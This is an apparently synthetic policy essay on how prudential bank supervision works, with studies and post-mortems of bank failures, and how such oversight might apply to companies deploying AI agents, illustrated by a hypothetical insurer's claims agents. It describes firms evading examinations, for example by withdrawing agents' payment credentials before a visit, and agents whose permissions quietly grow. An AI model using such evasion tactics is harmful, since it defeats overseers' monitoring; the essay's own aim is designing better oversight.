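# What prudential bank supervision can teach the continuous supervision of deployed AI agents

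## How bank supervision works and what it would cover for AI agents

Prudential bank supervision is the ongoing official oversight of how safely a bank runs its business. Supervisors read a bank's internal documents, question its staff, and demand changes, including changes that no written rule specifies. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of this work: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

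Some researchers want comparable oversight for artificial intelligence. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* for supervising the companies that build the most capable models. Hsu, a former acting comptroller of the OCC, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) start from the organisations that use AI agents in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, moving money or changing code. Supervision of such agents is hard to picture without knowing what bank supervisors do all year and why governments gave them the job.

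### Why banks have supervisors

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Depositors can withdraw their money today, while the mortgages their deposits fund may take decades to repay. If many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell loans and bonds quickly, often below their value. The losses reduce its capital, the funding from its owners that absorbs losses before they reach depositors and lenders. Depositors who withdraw early get their money but later ones may not, so even a rumour gives everyone a reason to rush to withdraw. Such a rush is called a run. In March 2023 several large American banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed after customers withdrew uninsured deposits. The preamble to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) traces those withdrawals to weaknesses in the banks' finances.

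A bank failure hurts people who had no say in how the bank was run. Borrowers lose their source of credit, employers cannot withdraw money for wages, and fear spreads to depositors at other banks. Deposit insurance, which the federal government introduced in the 1930s, removes most depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, but also their reason to care what the bank does with it. It leaves the insurance fund with the losses, while the bank's owners keep the gains from risky loans and can lose no more than their stake.

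Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, build their account of supervision on that arrangement. Bankers manage risk from day to day, the government holds whatever risk is left over because it has promised to stand behind the system, and supervision is the continuing negotiation over how to divide the risk between them. Menand (2021), in *Why Supervise Banks?*, explains supervision differently. Banks create money when they lend, because the deposit that a borrower receives is itself money, and Menand regards this as a public task that the state outsources to specially chartered firms. On this view, a supervisor is checking on a contractor. Conti-Brown and Vanatta reply that the history is too turbulent to fit one settled design. The disagreement matters for any extension to AI because many industries can push losses onto outsiders, but only banks have a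 state charter to create money.

### Rules, audits, licences and supervision

Regulation means writing rules for a whole class of firms, such as a minimum level of capital. Supervision deals with one firm at a time, and checking compliance with the rules is only part of it. The Federal Reserve's view of how large a part has changed. Conti-Brown and Vanatta compare its 2016 definition, which centres on monitoring firms and making sure they comply and operate safely, with one from 1954 that listed eleven functions. Those included advising bankers, requiring management to correct unsound conditions and liquidating banks. They think the 1954 definition describes the work better.

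A firm hires its own auditor, who gives an opinion on whether its accounts are accurate but cannot make a bank lend differently. A licensing decision comes before a firm starts operating, so it cannot take account of what the firm does afterwards. American bank agencies also make this kind of decision, and Menand lists their powers over new charters, mergers and new lines of business.

Wills reduces supervision to two powers: access to inside information, and discretion over what to do with it. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening a formal investigation. They can then choose a response, from informal guidance up to delaying a product or taking enforcement action. American banking law gives them unusually wide discretion. As Menand explains, the agencies may act whenever a practice is, in their opinion, "unsafe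 or unsound", and Congress left them to work out what those words mean. Supervisors also need discretion to use their access, because a large bank produces far more documents than any team can read and they have to decide where to look.

The main objection in principle to bank supervision is that it gives officials this much discretion. Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision, argued that supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy", because people should be able to see and predict how officials use power over them. Conti-Brown and Vanatta answer that supervision without discretion would lose what makes it distinct.

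### A year at a large bank

Outsiders see little of this routine. Economists and officers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe it in detail in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), drawing on interviews with supervisors there and internal staffing records, mostly from 2011 to 2014. They expressly leave open whether the system works well, a question other researchers have studied statistically.

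At the start of each year, a team assigned to one bank lists the main risks in its business and plans what to look into and when. For the largest firms, a committee of senior officials sets the final priorities, and the bank does not see the plan. In 2014 these teams averaged twelve people, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, such as credit or the bank's computer models.

The team then receives reports, some daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. It can also ask for any report the bank produces and look into the bank's internal reporting systems. Papers written for the board are of special interest because they show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision. Examiners (the supervisor's employees who inspect a firm's records, systems and staff) can't read everything closely, so they look mainly for changes. The team's head meets regularly with the chief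 executive and directors, and other members meet with finance, risk and business managers. Examiners often ask several people the same question, because conflicting answers can point to a problem. Regular monitoring of this kind, together with miscellaneous duties, took about 60% of the staff time spent on the largest firms in 2014.

If, for example, the reports show a jump in lending on office buildings, the team can open a targeted examination, an in-depth review of that subject. It writes to the bank to announce the examination and request records, and prepares a memo listing the questions to answer and the procedures to follow. Examiners then test individual transactions, write up their conclusions, present them at a closing meeting and send a formal report. This takes time to organise, and Eisenbach and colleagues found that teams often prefer a looser inquiry, with extra meetings and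 data requests, because they can start it sooner.

In a horizontal examination, supervisors examine the same question at several firms at the same time. This can reveal that a bank's practice is far out of line with its peers', even if it looked reasonable in isolation. The Federal Reserve also runs large annual programmes this way. Its 2016 review of capital planning covered 33 firms, and the Fed could restrict a firm's dividends if it objected to the firm's plan.

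When examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a supervisory finding, which is a written demand that the bank fix it. In the United States this is called a "matter requiring attention", and there is a more urgent version for problems that cannot wait. The bank drafts a plan to fix the problem, and the examiners check whether the bank has carried out the plan and whether the fix is likely to last. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones, compared with roughly 20 formal enforcement actions. About half of the ordinary findings were still open at the end of that period, and the rest had taken 1.4 years on average to close.

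If the bank delays, supervisors can escalate to a confidential agreement that may restrict its activities in the meantime, and then to a cease-and-desist order or a fine, which they normally publish. They can skip steps. In their most severe actions, the agencies can remove executives, end a bank's deposit insurance or revoke its charter. Menand argues that supervisors rarely need to use these powers because they are so extensive that bankers tend to settle the matter in private.

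The year's work feeds into a rating. For banks the system is CAMELS, named after its six components:

| Component | What examiners want to know |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Could the owners' funds absorb likely losses? |
| Asset quality | Will borrowers repay? |
| Management | Do directors and managers understand and control the risks? |
| Earnings | Does the bank make enough money to stay sound? |
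| Liquidity | Could it meet a wave of withdrawals? |
| Sensitivity to market risk | What would a change in interest rates or prices do to it? |

Each component and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5. The overall score is a judgement, not an average. The holding companies that own large banks get a separate rating, and a poor one can block mergers and growth. Ratings also depend on the method used to assign them. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reported that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. The Federal Reserve changed its method in between, so the rise alone doesn't show that management improved.

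Small banks get lighter supervision, with periodic examinations instead of a permanent team. The interim rule described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) lets more of them qualify for an 18-month examination cycle.

### What changed in 2026

American supervisors have been narrowing their own discretion. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises a rule that lets the OCC and the FDIC issue a finding only if a bank has broken a banking law, or has departed from generally accepted standards of prudence in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the insurance fund. Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to *OCC and FDIC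 finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Critics told them that sloppy procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their experience. A revision of CAMELS shifts the emphasis in the same direction. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies coordinate their standards, announced the final version on 4 December and recommended that its members adopt it (FFIEC, 2026). Campbell (2026) had reported in August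 that banks, credit unions and supervisors objected to the draft because it did not define its central phrase, "material financial risk".

### Why findings are confidential

Most findings and all of the working correspondence stay secret. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) restates the official reason, which is that bankers will speak more freely about their problems if what they disclose goes no further. Banks also worry that news of a serious criticism could start a run. A bank currently needs the OCC's approval in most cases to show the agency's material to an outsider, and unauthorised disclosure may bring criminal penalties. Proposals from the OCC and the FDIC would generally let banks share such material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential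 Supervisory Information* (2026).

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the supervisors. Eisenbach and colleagues could count findings because they worked inside the institution that issued them.

### One firm and the whole system

Most of the work described so far is microprudential: it concerns the safety of a single firm. Macroprudential oversight concerns the financial system as a whole, and the two aims can conflict. A bank that sells its bonds at the first sign of trouble may save itself, but if every bank sells the same bonds in the same week, the price collapses and all of them are worse off. The Federal Reserve pursues both aims, and its cross-firm reviews help it spot risks that many banks share. The OCC and the FDIC take a narrower view of their power to issue findings. When critics complained that the 2026 rule overlooked risks to the system, the agencies replied that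 such risks were not the focus of that power, though they expected attention to each bank's largest risks to strengthen the system too.

### An insurer whose agents settle claims

Suppose a home insurer uses AI agents to settle storm claims. An agent reads the policy, studies the customer's photographs, compares the repair quote with local prices and pays any valid claim up to $5,000. Larger claims go to a human adjuster. The company that trained the underlying AI model is the developer. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its tools, permissions and limits. One company can be both developer and deployer.

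How much could go wrong depends heavily on the deployer's choices. Hsu and colleagues sort agents into five tiers of autonomy. In the third tier, the claims agent would prepare each payment and wait for a person to approve it. In the fourth, it would handle whole claims and ask for help when unsure. In the fifth, it would make payments without prior approval, and software would block anything outside its limits.

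Now suppose a government body tests the model in January and approves it for release. In March the developer updates the model, and the agents start to mistake old water stains for storm damage. In May an engineer adds a tool that lets the agents change customers' bank details. In September, after a hurricane, a manager tries to clear the backlog by giving the agents credentials to pay up to $50,000. Only the March update changes the model that the government body approved, and it may look too minor to trigger a second review. The other two changes happen entirely inside the insurer.

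This is why Hsu and colleagues attach their proposed record to the deployment rather than the model. The record would name the model version, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable person as of a stated date, and a material change could void it. They point out that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. Keeping track of deployments is also a large job, since the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. The paper is a working draft and relies more on engineering reasoning and company examples than on counts of agent failures. Still, it is clear how changes to a deployment can change its risk, and approval before release cannot catch those changes. Such approval remains useful for catching faults in the model that every deployer would inherit.

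Much of a bank supervisor's yearly work would carry over in form. The insurer would send regular data on payments, reversals and complaints. Examiners would ask both the head of claims and the engineers who can raise a payment limit. In a targeted examination, they might reopen 200 settled claims and compare the agents' actual permissions with the approved ones. In a horizontal examination, they could ask ten insurers how each tests a model update before its agents use it. This would also serve a macroprudential purpose, since several insurers may rely on the same developer. A common-model failure is a fault in one underlying model that affects every deployer using it at the same time. It could look like a modest error at each insurer and still leave a whole region's claims wrongly settled.

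The 2026 standard for findings would suit AI agents poorly. Unapproved payment credentials are a control weakness even before they cause a loss, but an examiner who had to show a reasonable expectation of material financial harm might only be able to make an observation. The agents might also harm claimants by wrongly refusing them, which would make the insurer's own finances look better. CAMELS has a similar limitation. Five of its six components measure financial condition, so problems with agents would show up early only in the management component.

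Four other banking practices would also apply to the insurer. On-site examiners would sit with the claims staff and inspect the agents' logs and live permission settings. A stress test, which estimates how a firm would fare in a specified bad scenario, might combine a hurricane that triples claims with a model update that makes the agents overpay. A living will, a firm's plan for being wound down without stopping services that others depend on, would have to specify who would pay outstanding claims if the insurer collapsed and its agents lost access to the model. If the insurer sold policies in both Germany and Canada, its supervisors in the two countries would meet in a supervisory college, a standing group of the authorities that oversee an international firm, to compare what their examiners had learned about the agents that the two branches share.

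## What statistical studies find when banks are examined more or less

Supervisors send more examiners to the banks that worry them, so heavily examined banks tend to look worse than others even if examination helps. Suppose examination cuts a weak bank's chance of failing in a given year from 10% to 5%, while strong banks are rarely examined and have a 1% chance. The heavily examined banks would still fail five times as often as the others.

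This sorting is strong in practice. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used the Federal Reserve's internal time records and found that banks with the three worst ratings took up two to three times as many supervisory hours as highly rated ones. The bias can also run the other way. Manela (2018), discussing a paper on thrift supervision, pointed out that a bad economy can make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time, which would make light supervision look more harmful than it is.

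Early comparisons between countries were discouraging. The economist Ross Levine concluded in 2005 that in most countries, stronger supervisory powers held back banking and led to more corruption in lending. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, quote this conclusion and suspect that sorting explains why earlier research found so little benefit. Sorting may not explain everything, because supervisors' discretion could well do harm in a corrupt state, and Levine made an exception for countries with the best political institutions.

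More recent researchers have looked for banks that received more or less examination for reasons unrelated to their health.

### Risk-taking

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, are banks that mainly make home loans. Texans had sought the move since the 1950s, and the official reason was better transport. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 quit rather than relocate. Only two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts, and scrutiny took about two years to return to normal.

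Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared changes after the move at the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with changes at thrifts elsewhere that followed the same federal rules. The share of assets in risky property investments, such as construction loans, rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points. Thrifts had capital of only about 3.5% of their assets on average, so modest losses on the extra loans could have made many of them insolvent. The district's thrifts also used accounting devices to look safer than they were. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly compared with other thrifts', while their core capital fell by about 1% of assets.

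The result held when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with Missouri, where oil mattered little, and when they left out Texas, which suggests that oil was not the cause. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change, so other regional causes are also less likely. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the growth in risk-taking stopped. The visiting staff had no inside knowledge of the individual thrifts, which is mildly encouraging for any new supervisor of AI agents.

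Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the added risk caused about 24 more failures and cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call the calculation naive because it applies failure patterns from other districts to the extra risk in this one. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been short of capital a year before they closed, which means the authorities were slow to shut them. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), draws the same conclusions.

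The episode bears on the discretion that Wills puts at the centre of supervision. The people who quit belonged to the division whose agents could judge the quality of loans and press boards for changes. The district lost fewer of its separate examiners, who checked thrifts' books for compliance with the rules. But examinations also fell by 28%, and many shrank to part-day visits, so the effect of losing the division's staff is hard to separate from the effect of examining less. The evidence also comes from one district, soon after Congress had given thrifts new ways to take risks. Supervision there nearly vanished, so the episode does not settle whether a working supervisor should hire more people.

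Hirtle and colleagues come closer to an answer. The boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts date from 1913, and the size of the banks inside them now varies widely between districts. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. Each district's supervisors concentrate on their own biggest banks, so a mid-sized bank gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small. The largest few banks in each district received at least twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and ratings would predict.

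The researchers matched each of these banks with two similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The closely supervised banks had about 25% fewer problem loans, and their earnings fluctuated 40% less. The differences were largest during industry downturns. The result for problem loans is statistically weak (significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%), and the two groups' capital ratios did not differ. A region's leading banks might also be safer for other reasons, such as a loyal customer base. The researchers matched banks on local market share but say they cannot rule this out.

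Rezende and Wu compared banks just above and just below a size threshold that affects how often they must be examined. Regulators must examine American banks at least every 12 months, but can wait up to 18 months for healthy banks with assets below the threshold, which was $250 million until 2006 and $500 million afterwards. Banks just below it went 98 days longer between examinations, on average, than banks just above. Rezende and Wu estimate that shortening the gap by 100 days reduces problem loans by 0.64% of all loans and raises the annual return on equity by 1.68 percentage points. A simple correlation in the same data shows almost no relationship between examination frequency and these outcomes.

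The estimate for problem loans is suspiciously large, because they averaged only about 1% of all loans and a three-month difference in the time between visits would account for more than half of that. The threshold also moved just before the financial crisis, which may have affected banks of different sizes differently. The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size, and is reason enough to watch problem loans at the community banks that moved to the 18-month cycle in 2026.

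### Admitting losses

A bank can put off admitting a loss by lending a failing customer enough to keep up its payments. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens to such loans when inspectors arrive unannounced. The sample covers Italian mutual banks, which are small local lenders, from 2010 to 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy listed about 143 of them as eligible for inspection and had enough staff to visit 77. A computer program ranked the eligible banks, and each region had to get its share of visits. The researchers argue that this made the final choice close to random, and inspected and uninspected banks looked similar beforehand. But the ranking formula is secret, so the researchers could not see it, and supervisors added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a tip-off.

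The inspectors, usually a team of five, read loan files and the bank's correspondence with borrowers. Within three months, inspected banks had raised the amount of loans they classed as bad by about 3.6% and had set aside more money for losses. The increase came from weak loans that the banks had been reporting as healthy, not from a sudden collapse in the borrowers' businesses.

Examination increased reported bad loans in Italy and reduced bad loans in the United States. Both results count in its favour, because an inspection first exposes losses that already exist and may then discourage new ones. The next quarter's figures alone would have made the Italian inspections look like a failure.

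Supervisors can get some of this effect without a visit. Brazil's central bank uses software to find inconsistencies in the data banks send it. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, found that when supervisors acted on what the software flagged, banks corrected the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak firms. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's remote surveillance of some banks. These banks then managed their reported earnings more, and their stock-market value fell by 7% relative to their book value. Shareholders seem to have valued the free monitoring, and the banks appear to have replaced part of it with costly internal audits.

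*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studies American banks in the financial crisis that began in 2007. It finds that stricter supervision led banks to admit more losses and made closure more likely, and that supervisors closed weak banks sooner and at lower cost to the insurance fund. The number of failures is therefore an awkward measure of a supervisor's success, because the supervisor usually decides when a bank has failed.

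### Lending and growth

Hirtle and colleagues found no sign that supervision restricts credit, as critics including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent say it does. The closely supervised banks in their study grew as fast as the others and were just as profitable. In Italy, lending fell by 2.3% after an inspection and recovered within seven quarters. According to Passalacqua and colleagues, the entire fall was in lending to firms in poor condition, and healthier firms got more credit. Employment in the most affected provinces dropped as weak firms closed, then rose after two years.

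*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10% at banks that moved to stricter supervisors after the US government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011. The closure affected a tenth of American depository institutions, according to another version of the paper. The increase was mostly at banks with plenty of capital, and especially at those that changed how they managed their business. Because the banks got a new agency as well as stricter treatment, the estimate cannot separate the effect of strictness from the effects of anything else the new agencies did differently.

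The newest studies find clearer drawbacks to supervision. Correia and colleagues report that strict supervision of troubled banks can reduce credit, and Degryse and colleagues report that losing credit changed how weak firms in Brazil later performed. Whether this hurts the economy depends on whether those firms were viable. Fast growth is not always a benefit either. The thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 grew 15% to 21% more than thrifts elsewhere over about two years, and taxpayers paid for much of the losses that followed.

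Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues found in *Stressed Banks* that banks sold risky securities and cut lending after the European Central Bank announced a large check of their assets, then took the risk back on once the review was over. In the meantime, investors outside the banking system bought much of what the banks sold. A company could do the same with AI agents by withdrawing their payment credentials before an announced examination and restoring them the week after, or by moving the work to a contractor that no examiner visits.

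### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from small or ordinary banks. Emmons (2012), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Rezende and Wu that their paper was about community banks and offered no general evidence on large American banks or on other countries. Hirtle and colleagues left the largest banks out of their sample because no lower-ranked bank was big enough to match them. The largest bank they could match had just under $100 billion in assets. One exception is *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, in which Bonfim and colleagues studied two special inspection programmes in Portugal in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors examined eight of the country's largest banks, and lending to failing firms fell.

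Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Italy wrote the most detailed of these studies, often using confidential data that outsiders can't check. Central banks have a stake in the results. The studies may still be right, and Granja and Leuz, who are university researchers, also found benefits.

Loans also change slowly. A bad loan made in 1984 was probably still on the thrift's books in 1986, where an examiner could find it. Rezende and Wu still saw fewer problem loans three years after banks were examined more often. An insurer, by contrast, can change its AI agents' permissions in an afternoon, and a model update can make the previous week's checks out of date, so the benefit of an examination could fade within days.

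The studies are weakest on rare disasters. Hirtle and colleagues had too few failures in their sample to analyse, so they used loan quality and earnings instead. Kandrac and Schlusche could estimate failures only because so many thrifts failed in the 1980s, including 26% of those outside the affected district. These studies don't show whether examiners would catch a fault that does no visible harm for years and then hits every firm at once.

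### A test for companies that deploy agents

An insurance regulator could run a cleaner test than any of these studies by examining insurers in random order. If 120 insurers used AI agents to settle claims and the regulator had enough examiners to visit 30 of them every six months, it could reach them all within two years. The insurers still waiting would serve as a comparison group. Because every insurer would eventually be examined, this would be easier to defend than permanently exempting half of them.

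The regulator should keep the order of examinations secret, because banks prepared for the European review. It should also draw lots separately among the customers of each AI developer. Otherwise a faulty update to one model might affect mostly insurers that examiners had already visited, and make the examinations look harmful.

A good examination might make an insurer report more incidents, so incident reports would be a poor main outcome, just as the Italian bad loans were. A better one is the share of agent actions that exceed approved limits, such as a payment above the ceiling or an unauthorised change to a customer's bank details. Each quarter the regulator would take a random sample of 1,000 logged actions from each of the 120 insurers, and reviewers would grade them without knowing which insurers had been examined. The regulator would have to fix the limits at the start, since an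 insurer could otherwise improve its score by loosening them. Bank statements would help to catch payments missing from the logs.

Two other measures would help the regulator interpret the result. It could track the quantity and quality of incident reports, as Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) did for the reports that Italian banks filed around inspections in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Oversight on Banks' Suspicious Transaction Reporting*. The regulator should also record how many claims the agents handle, because an insurer that takes its agents off difficult claims will break fewer limits, but its customers may wait longer for their money.

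Halfway through, the regulator could compare the 60 insurers already examined with the 60 still waiting. If 2% of actions exceed the limits on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between insurers, the comparison would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall to 1%, but would probably miss a fall to 1.7%. It could not show whether examination prevents severe agent failures, because they would be too rare. If one insurer in 200 had such a failure each year, there would be about one every two years among all 120.

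Collecting logs from every insurer is also a form of supervision, and the results from Brazil and the Federal Reserve suggest that remote monitoring changes behaviour by itself, so the test would measure what a visit adds to monitoring. If visited and unvisited insurers behaved the same, visits might be useless, or monitoring might already achieve most of what visits would, at a lower cost. The regulator could distinguish between these explanations by requiring a further random group of insurers to keep their logs, and looking at them only after the test is over.

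## What official inquiries found after the bank failures of 2008 and 2023

When a large bank fails, officials usually investigate what its supervisors knew and did. The investigators can read confidential files and interview examiners, so they can follow one case far more closely than is possible in a statistical study. They also look at large, sudden failures, which were too rare for the statistical studies to provide much evidence about.

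Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that official inquiries give no insight into the banks that examiners steered away from trouble in time. He adds that a decision that seemed reasonable when it was made looks careless once everyone knows the bank collapsed. The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote its review of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in less than seven weeks, and they acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they worked quickly and with hindsight.

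In the main cases from 2008 and 2023, supervisors saw a danger but did not act on it, failed to see it, acted too slowly, or looked at only one firm when many shared the danger.

### Seeing a danger and leaving it alone

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme to supervise investment banks. Firms joined because they could calculate their capital by a more favourable method, and because the European Union would otherwise have restricted their operations there. The SEC was the main supervisor of five of them, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. It had about 13 people to monitor the firms and seven to inspect them. The New York Fed later assigned about that many people to a single large bank.

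Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in the week of 10 March 2008. On Friday the New York Fed lent it emergency money through JPMorgan Chase, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy it. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the SEC's staff had known about many of the firm's weaknesses but did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The firm had borrowed heavily, and its holdings of mortgage securities had grown beyond its own internal limits before it joined the SEC's supervision programme. Its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked close to the traders they were supposed to check. The SEC had also admitted the firm to the programme before inspectors finished their work.

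Bear Stearns also met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, which gave the staff less reason to intervene. To meet the liquidity requirement, the firm had to hold enough cash to last a year without unsecured loans (loans with no collateral). But in March 2008 lenders refused to lend even against high-quality collateral.

The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, so did not claim that better supervision would have saved it. When SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme that September, he blamed its design, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" because firms could leave at any time. He may be right, but the staff never tried to limit Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings, so they never found out whether the firm would have refused.

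The same thing could easily happen at the insurer whose AI agents settle storm claims. In June, examiners notice that an engineer has given the agents a tool for changing customers' bank details. Nobody has lost money, the insurer is profitable and no rule forbids the tool, so the examiners make a note and take no further action. The inspector general's audit recommended a formal system for tracking problems until somebody resolves them. Here, such a system could set a deadline for resolving the concern about the tool and require a senior official to sign any decision to leave it in place.

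### Failing to see it

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that relied on financial markets for much of its funding. When those markets froze in August 2007, it needed help from the Bank of England, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008. Internal auditors at its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of this funding model. After their last full assessment, in early 2006, the supervisors had not set the bank a programme of improvements and had allowed three years until the next assessment. The authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, called the supervision unacceptable but said better supervision might not have changed the outcome.

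SVB's supervisors visited every year but missed much of the risk. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with roughly 45% across the industry. SVB put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

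The Fed's standard measures made SVB look safe. One treated most ordinary accounts as stable "core" deposits, whatever their size, so SVB's huge uninsured accounts counted in its favour. Its bonds looked safe because the government backed them. Tarullo reports that examiners seem to have been reassured by this without considering how much value the bonds would lose if interest rates rose.

Good ratings then reduced the scrutiny that might have corrected them. SVB had the top rating for liquidity from 2017 to 2021, and under the Fed's guidelines, examiners were to look less closely at areas that seemed low-risk. One person typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly.

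The Fed also sorts banks into supervisory tiers by size. In 2018 it raised the threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed SVB's move into that tier by at least three years. After the move, SVB's supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists as its first finding that the supervisory approach for smaller banks did not change as SVB's risks changed.

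An insurer's reports could mislead examiners in much the same way. Suppose the examiners judge the claims agents by how many payments customers dispute. After the March update, the agents overpay for old water stains. Customers rarely dispute overpayments, so the dispute rate falls and the agents appear to have improved. Thresholds based on the insurer's size would also work badly, because agents could go from handling 5% of claims to 80% in a few months without the insurer growing. It would be better to base the intensity of supervision on how much money the agents can pay out without a person's approval.

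### Acting too slowly

A new supervisory team took over responsibility for SVB in 2021 and soon recognised that the bank was badly run, but it did not lower the bank's ratings until August 2022.

| Date | Evidence available to supervisors | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | SVB breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off | Rated the bank 2 (satisfactory) overall and 1 (strong) for liquidity every year |
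| May 2021 | Risk controls had not kept up with growth | Gave the same ratings again |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings, but postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| July–August 2022 | SVB failed its own liquidity stress test | Lowered management and the overall rating to 3, and liquidity only to 2 |
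| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued the first finding on the subject |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion since January | Continued to draft an enforcement agreement |

The new team considered lowering the governance rating in autumn 2021. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that. Federal Reserve staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it. The reviewers thought this pressure had contributed to the delays but found its effect hard to judge. By their account, some of the blame falls on the period when Randal Quarles was vice chair for supervision. The delays continued after Michael Barr, who commissioned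 the review, succeeded Quarles in July 2022. Tarullo notes that the shortcomings at the banks that failed in 2023 persisted under both Republican and Democratic appointees.

The clearest missed chance was the stress test, which by the end of August 2022 showed SVB about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The bank and its supervisors called the shortfall "operational", meaning SVB owned enough bonds but had not arranged how to turn them into cash. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the shortfall apparently breached a binding rule, and an urgent finding would have been appropriate. In October the bank changed the test's assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in 2023. In 2022 they also discussed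 a review of interest-rate risk but put it off until the third quarter of 2023, as Kitco (2023) reported.

Meanwhile, several offices spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that would have required SVB to fix its main weaknesses. The draft that the reviewers cite is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank failed.

Two days earlier, SVB had announced it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. On 9 March its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Together, these came to about 85% of its deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* puts the withdrawals at about $10 billion over eight days at Wachovia in 2008 and $19 billion over 16 days at Washington Mutual. In dollars per day, withdrawals at SVB were more than 30 times as fast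 as at either bank. In 2022, SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility. The reviewers believe better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

Although hindsight makes some of these decisions look worse than they were, supervisors had identified SVB as unusually weak while there was still time to act. It had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, most of which survived.

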